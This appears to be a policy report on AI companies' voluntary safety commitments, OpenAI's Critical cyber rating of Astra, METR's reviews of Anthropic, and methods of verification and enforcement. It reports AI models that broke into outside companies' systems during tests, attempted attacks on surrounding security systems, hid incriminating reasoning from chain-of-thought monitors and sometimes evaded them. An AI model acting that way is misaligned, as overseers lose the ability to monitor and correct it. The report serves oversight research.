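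## Whether companies have kept their promises

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise based on a vague threshold, but AI companies have also made promises that outsiders can check. In Seoul they promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date. Several of the same companies had already made commitments to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing and security. The companies also said they would act if a model crossed a threshold. That promise matters most, but it has the shortest record because OpenAI did not have to act on the highest level of its framework until August 2026.

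### Who published a framework

The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, gave this picture of the 20 signatories in March 2025, a month later:

| What they had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
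| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

At most twelve of the 20 therefore met the deadline. METR counted the same twelve again in December 2025. By then xAI had replaced its draft with a final version, but no company that missed the deadline had caught up in the ten months since, and none had faced any obvious consequences.

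The twelve include all the largest American developers, so 60% understates how much of the frontier the frameworks cover. The biggest gap is in China, whose three signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are all in the bottom row. Chinese companies have made safety promises at home, and METR links to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how closely China's AI Safety Commitments match the Seoul ones. But a similar promise can't replace a framework, because it doesn't specify a company's thresholds or what the company will do on reaching one. Mistral, a European company, also had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline. It signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

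### The promises to the White House

The commitments companies made to the White House were mostly about conduct, which is harder to check than a promise to publish a document. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and protect unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

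Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Because the eight commitments did not specify what would count as fulfilling them, the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. For instance, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

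The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies did by far the worst on weight security, scoring 17% on average. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies, including Meta, NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about half of the available points.

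A company could score zero here because it guards its weights poorly, or because it guards them well but does not publicly explain how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that companies promised public disclosure under only one of the eight commitments. Some companies may also have scored zero because the commitment suited them poorly. The White House asked for the same security measures from companies that mostly build on other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

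The high scores, like SaferAI's, are based only on companies' own documents, so they partly reflect how well those documents are written. Some indicators are also very easy to meet, because almost any large AI company can show that it "advances" safety research. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much of its promised conduct it has documented. Nobody checked whether the documents were accurate, and the White House had not set up a way to check them.

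Still, the study found that for nearly half of the indicators, on average, companies did not publish enough for a reader to tell whether they were keeping their promises. They had good reason to publicize that they were keeping a high-profile promise to a president, and could usually have said something without giving away secrets.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to the best-known accusation that a company had broken the Seoul commitments. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March, labelled "experimental", but did not publish a *model card* (a developer's account of a model's tests and limits) until mid-April. Critics said the first version lacked detail, and Google added more at the end of the month.

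In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating its Seoul promises. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had examined the model. Time reported that AISI had received the model only after its public release. Google had earlier said that the model card was missing because the release was experimental.

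The two sides mostly disagree about what Google had promised, and neither has the facts badly wrong. The Seoul commitments set no date for a company's public report and do not require outside testing, so it is difficult to show a breach from the wording alone. But a report that arrives three weeks after the public starts using a model is of little help to anyone who wanted to object to the release, and calling a model "experimental" does not reduce its risk if anyone can use it. The promise to report is weak if a company can postpone its report by choosing a different label.

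### OpenAI's first Critical model

A company faces the most pressure to reinterpret its promises when a valuable new model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case so far.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each main category of risk. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

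- It can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's prescribed response was to halt further development until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had no such standard in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that point.

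It did not manage to. This is how the following year's events unfolded, mostly by OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | An unreleased OpenAI model breaks into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI later pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra, a different model, is Critical. It pauses internal work on Astra that falls short of stricter security controls |
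| 18 August | OpenAI reports that its largest planned training run is on hold, and that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

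OpenAI did act on its doubts about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced them the day after reaching that conclusion, before it had released the model or finished testing it. It introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%, and a significant number of research projects were still on hold eleven days after the first announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented this as keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

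It is less clear whether OpenAI did what the framework required, because it stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a written Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical in early August, and that the new requirements were in place by the time it did. The framework allows both readings because it requires OpenAI to halt once a model is Critical, but has no rule about halting when the company cannot rule out that a model is Critical. OpenAI's August posts also describe the new controls as measures taken, with few pass-or-fail criteria for later models.

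The pauses also had mixed causes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI held larger runs for longer, until it had set higher standards for their training environments. So the most dramatic step, stopping training, was at least partly a response to an accident, and the Critical threshold may have had little to do with it.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

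Under the framework, OpenAI could release Astra only if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not define this phrase with a number. OpenAI's leadership decides without needing anyone outside the company to agree, after a recommendation from the internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a committee of the board.

Some of OpenAI's published evidence is encouraging. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

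Astra's refusals are only one layer of protection, and OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and restrictions on who can use the most advanced cyber features. But the remaining 8.5% of jailbreak attempts would be a lot to let through if the other layers were weak. Monitoring has also become less reliable. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thought the overall risk acceptable because Astra was also less likely to misbehave. That may well be right, but it means OpenAI is relying more on the model's good behaviour while that behaviour is becoming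 harder to check.

The rating itself has the best outside support of any part of the case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

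Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited these results to argue against it, so it counts in OpenAI's favour that it applied the label anyway.

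AISI's later tests suggest that decision was correct. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12. AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company might have been harder to attack.

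AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are good evidence that the models crossed the threshold but don't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had most reason to err in its own favour on that second question. The results also appeared almost three months after the public got access to GPT-6 Astra.

### An earlier dispute, and a gap in the framework

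OpenAI had already faced a complaint about the lower threshold. After it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a watchdog group accused it of breaking its own safety commitments and so violating a new Californian law. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's framework is unclear about which models need safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, before the company uses them internally on a large scale. It requires these safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, but the passage explaining the danger refers to models that combine cyber skill with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. A critic can read the requirement as covering every model rated High for cyber, and OpenAI can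 read it as covering only those with both abilities. The second reading leaves a lot to OpenAI's own judgement, because the company had no settled test for autonomy and listed it among the capabilities that needed more research.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different problem, a gap in what the framework covered. OpenAI wrote it mainly around deployment, meaning the release of a model or its wide use by staff, but the break-in happened during a test. The company later acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other use of models with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest. It also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but had not applied them to the test. A company could comply with the wording of such a framework and still have this accident,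 so compliance is an incomplete measure of safety even where outsiders can verify it.

### Rewriting the promises in 2026

The Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks, and two of the most important ones came up for revision in 2026.

Anthropic was the first to revise its policy, in February, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protection, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that tests often don't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports, one of which METR later reviewed.

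The argument about rivals is serious, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the original promise. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point was getting closer. By August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That may be correct, but outsiders now have to assess the report's reasoning, whereas before they could have checked whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company had stopped.

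OpenAI announced its revision on 18 August, in the middle of the Astra case. It wanted to unify its safeguards across training and deployment, and to account for the abilities of future models and the settings in which they work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. OpenAI also said the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release, which addresses the gap that the incident exposed.

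Judging by the companies' stated reasons, OpenAI's revision seems to tighten its rules and Anthropic's seems to loosen them, at least on when to stop. But OpenAI was rewriting the rules for Critical models while deciding whether its first Critical model complied with them. It did keep the thresholds fixed during that time, and in September it tested Astra against the same two conditions it had published in 2025. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals with weaker safeguards, much like the one in Anthropic's framework of May 2025. OpenAI would have to announce any use of this clause, and it does not invoke it in its posts on Astra.

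### What companies would have done anyway

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that these commitments made safety frameworks and testing before release a normal part of the business. For frameworks, the timing supports their argument. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the same fortnight in February 2025, within days of the deadline set at the Seoul summit, very probably because of that deadline. The summit did not prompt the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had them.

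Companies also learned from one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. Once a few companies have published frameworks, it is easier for the next one to do so and harder for a company to justify refusing.

The evidence on testing is weaker. OpenAI had already published the findings of outside testers on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments. Companies also have commercial reasons to test, since customers are less likely to buy a model that could embarrass them. The 53% average from Wang and colleagues doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies do, because nobody scored the same companies on the same indicators before they signed. Larger companies may have scored higher because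 they employ more people to do this work and write about it.

A better study would compare changes among signatories with changes among similar companies that did not sign. The estimated effect would be:

(signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of signatories that publish test results with each release rises from 30% to 70%, while the share of non-signatories that do so rises from 10% to 30%. The estimated effect of the commitments would be the difference between the two increases, 40 minus 20, or 20 percentage points.

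Even this comparison would be far from conclusive. Companies that sign may be the ones that already planned to improve, which would make the effect look too large. An underestimate is also likely. If the commitments made testing normal, companies that never signed would have started testing too, and the calculation would subtract part of the effect that defenders claim. There are also few frontier developers to compare. Laws in California and the EU now require some of the same practices, so any improvement since those laws took effect is poor evidence that voluntary promises work.

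Dated records from inside the companies would help more. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done and changed because of a commitment, for example six months after making it. Budgets, hiring plans and release schedules from before and after signing could also show what changed. A researcher could also compare practices that companies promised with equally useful ones that they did not. If both improved at the same rate, the promise probably made little difference.

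The best evidence of whether the framework changed what OpenAI did in the Astra case would be a record of its discussions around 6 August 2026, when it concluded that the model might be Critical. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and might have tightened its controls without any framework. If the record shows that someone wanted to continue as before and lost the argument because of the written threshold, the framework made a difference.

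## How compliance can be checked

*Verification* means checking whether a party is keeping its promises without relying on its word alone. Outsiders cannot get most of the evidence about safety promises, because it is in a company's logs, on its chips or in its employees' memories. For example, only OpenAI has the record of its own discussions about Astra.

Without verification, penalties cannot deter anyone. Suppose breaking a promise is worth *G* to a company, the penalty is *P*, and the chance of detection is *d*. A company that weighs only costs and benefits will keep the promise if *d* × *P* is greater than *G*. If the breach is worth $1 billion and the penalty is $5 billion, the chance of detection has to be above 20%. If the chance is zero, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Damage to a company's reputation also depends on detection, because the public can't blame a company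 for a breach that nobody hears about.

A country willing to hold back may still refuse if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason why agreements on AI may depend on verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They add that a check can work without uncovering a violation. If a party refuses to cooperate, the others can presume that it is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

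### What a checker would need to see

| Promise | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed within a compute limit | Records of which chips the developer used, and for how long | The developer may have left out part of the run |
| The company tested the model before release | Dated test results, tied to that exact model | The company may have released a different version |
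| The safeguards work | Freedom for outsiders to attack them | Failed attacks say little about attacks nobody tried |
| The company kept a pause | A continuous account of what its chips were doing | The work may have moved elsewhere |

Compute limits and pauses are the hardest commitments to check, because the checker has to establish that something did not happen. A test produces results that can be inspected, but no single document can show that a company never trained a second model. The checker has to account for nearly everything the company's chips did to establish that.

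Some promises are too vague to check. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is true of companies' current claims about losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims. In her view, investigators should first produce much more evidence about the risk, as scientists would, and publish as much of it as they can.

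### Self-reporting

A company that reports on itself can see everything but chooses what to publish. Its reports can still be informative when they include facts that a company concerned only with its image would leave out. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other awkward disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

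Even a company that wants to be candid can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

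The fourth incident came to light before METR had analysed those transcripts, because having to prepare them for an outsider exposed the mistake. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic ran it itself and relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Independent evaluation* is testing or review of a model by people who do not work for its developer. Evaluators see what the company agrees to show them, and the value of their work depends heavily on the terms they work under. METR's work on Anthropic's report of August 2026 is a good example because METR published the terms along with its conclusions.

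Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, for roughly three reasons. The models probably lacked strong covert abilities. Anthropic was unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. And if a model was misaligned, safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

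METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is also the reason least likely to last, since each new model is more capable.

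The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall rating but would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR had much better access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

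| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Faster AI research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal report, other company data and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact the review | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Better access therefore gave METR more evidence, but the public saw less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who worries about a race. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much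 more than would be ideal".

Brinsa gives an example of how the public and private evidence differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers with more confidence than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

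In both projects, the withheld material was less reassuring than what Anthropic had published. This gives readers of a redacted safety report some reason to assume that the full version is less reassuring too, although two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic did allow METR to reveal the difference. It also helps if an evaluator can read both versions, which Anthropic had allowed as early as 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

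The veto in the October terms matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public can't learn much from the absence of bad reviews if a company can suppress them. Anthropic has since changed its terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October that gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

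Some critics think no arrangement of this kind can work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company take in evaluators, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

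METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company, but the other two objections are harder to answer. A team of six cannot read much of a company's output when a single search covers hundreds of millions of transcripts. An evaluator that could lose its access also has a reason to avoid some disputes, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

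### Employees as a source

Employees know things that an evaluator would not think to ask about. They are especially useful for checking the promises that are hardest to verify, because even a secret training run needs staff. Suppose 100 employees know of a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 0.5%, the figure drops to about 39%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the chance of detection depends on whether employees feel safe reporting a breach.

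The policymakers who signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI also signed, a month after a public dispute with three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts that The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

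OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust but was not more specific.

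Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

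These accounts are partly compatible, since someone can talk to an approved evaluator in a way that breaks a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But the dispute could weaken checks on OpenAI either way. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably share less.

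It is unclear whether the channels in the Paris Call would help in a case like this. A confidential line to a government suits an employee who wants to report a breach, but independent evaluation also depends on ordinary conversations, such as an engineer explaining what a log means or mentioning that a safeguard is often switched off. Employees need clear permission for those conversations, preferably in writing and before the evaluator arrives.

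### Official inspection

A law can give official inspectors powers that private evaluators lack, such as demanding documents, entering a data centre and questioning staff. The company also can't end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. AISI reportedly received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did, which would be much less likely if testers could insist on seeing a model before its release.

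Some checks on a computing limit are quite simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These inspections could start immediately wherever governments allow access. However, a chip count shows only how much computing a company could do. To establish what it did, inspectors also need records of the work and a way to test whether those records are true.

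Inspectors can confirm that a company ran a test, but like everyone else, they have trouble judging whether the test was any good. They also need to understand the technology well enough to notice what is missing. Their authority normally ends at the border, and they may be of little use if their own government is breaking the agreement.

### Verification between rival states

Checks between rival states have to work against a government that is determined to cheat and has plenty of money and skilled people. They also have to protect the secrets of states that comply, because no state is likely to let a rival's inspectors copy its best model.

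Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Two cover the work a state declares. One confirms that its models and their outputs came from the claimed process, and the other that the test results are genuine. The remaining two are meant to detect undeclared work, either in known data centres or on chips the state has hidden. The paper, which draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, proposes six "layers" of verification. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance largely independently of the others.

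| Layer | How it would work | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their activity | Work that differs from what the state declared | Some features are common, but security problems remain; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Could work with existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
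| Sensors | Meters measure, for example, a data centre's power use | More activity than the declared work can explain | Needs new equipment and secure sites for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Any breach that they know about, including hidden sites | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Inconsistent accounts | Simple and with precedents; people may lie successfully |
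| National intelligence | Agencies spy, as they already do | Potentially any breach | Available now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that use people are nearly ready, but most of those that use equipment are not. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they found, but many of the technologies exist only as proposals. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement would not have to wait for all of it.

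The proposals protect secrets mainly by letting inspectors check a claim without seeing the information behind it. For example, a state could declare that a group of chips spent a week training a particular model. A small computing centre that both sides have secured would rerun part of that work, and the inspectors would learn whether the results matched without seeing the model. Tests could also run inside a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so neither would see the other's sensitive data. Both governments would examine the monitoring devices beforehand, because a network tap could otherwise be used for spying.

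A narrow scope also helps. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, which excludes ordinary businesses and most researchers. Whistleblowers would report on specified subjects and would not go public. For equipment that could also switch chips off, the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any action, so that no single government could use an inspection system as a weapon.

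Military computing is the hardest case. If an agreement exempted military data centres, they would be the obvious place for a forbidden training run. Without an exemption, militaries would have to accept a rival's devices in some of their most sensitive buildings. Confidential checks make this more plausible, but a military would have to trust them completely, and no such check has yet been through the years of hostile testing that might justify that trust.

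### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Sceptics object that these checks rely on counting chips and calculations, but developers keep learning to do more with fewer of both. A cheating state could also divide a training run among many small sites, or use chips it has kept secret.

In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The remaining 1.1 million or so are too few to hide the smallest forbidden training run, which takes seven million. But if better algorithms reduce the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the same model will take about 0.8 million chip-hours after two years. Governments would have to lower the limit to keep prohibiting it, and the unexplained 5% would then be enough to hide a violation.

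Distributed training makes compliance harder to check. Ten data centres with the same gap would together have nearly 11 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the original run if the developer could link them efficiently.

Scher and Thiergart accept that both problems are real, and conclude that verifying a ban on large training runs "appears difficult". To deal with hidden capacity, they mainly propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips at the factory and track them from there. Inspectors would probably also have to monitor fairly small data centres, since even 5,000 chips could contribute to a larger run.

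Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

Baker and colleagues rely more on having several layers of checks. Six independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation would together expose it about 88% of the time. A hidden data centre might avoid the sensors and network taps, but its staff could still reveal it and foreign intelligence could still notice it. The layers might fail together, though, in a state that can both silence its employees and make its own chips.

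Researchers have less of an answer to the problem of algorithms. Baker and colleagues point out that checking whether a state obeyed a technical rule does not show whether the rule prevents the danger. Their methods could also verify rules about test results, so an agreement would not have to rely only on a compute limit. But it would then need tests that reliably measure the danger, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the science of such tests was still at an early stage. If a few hundred chips were ever enough to train a dangerous model, the project would be too small for the system Baker and colleagues describe.

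Governments can at least keep compliance from becoming harder to check. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that need to start early, because inspectors who begin late will first have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

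## Why enforcement matters and what it would require

Inspectors may find a forbidden training run, but someone must then act on the finding. *Enforcement* means penalizing a party that breaks its promise. None of the texts from Bletchley to the Paris Call sets a penalty, so a signatory that breaks its promise risks little more than bad publicity. How much this matters depends on how much the signatory promised to do.

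### When breaking a promise pays

The earlier comparison of a company's gain with its likely penalty also works for states, and for losses other than fines. Let *G* again be the gain from a breach, *p* the chance of detection, and *L* everything the party loses if others detect it, which might include customers, staff, access to chips and the trust of other governments. Keeping the promise pays when

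*G* < *p* × *L*

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 30. If *p* is 0.2, the expected loss is only 6, so breaking the promise is the better choice. If better inspection raises *p* to 0.5, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile. Governments could also achieve this by leaving *p* at 0.2 and raising *L* above 50.

But detection doesn't guarantee punishment. Let *q* be the chance that somebody acts on a breach once it is known, so that the expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*. With *p* at 0.5 and *L* at 30, an even chance that governments won't act cuts the expected loss to 7.5, making it worthwhile to break the promise again. This problem is worst for very large penalties, because governments hesitate to use them. With *p* still at 0.5, a penalty of 100 that they would impose one time in twenty gives an expected loss of only 2.5, compared with 12 for a penalty of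 30 that they would impose four times in five.

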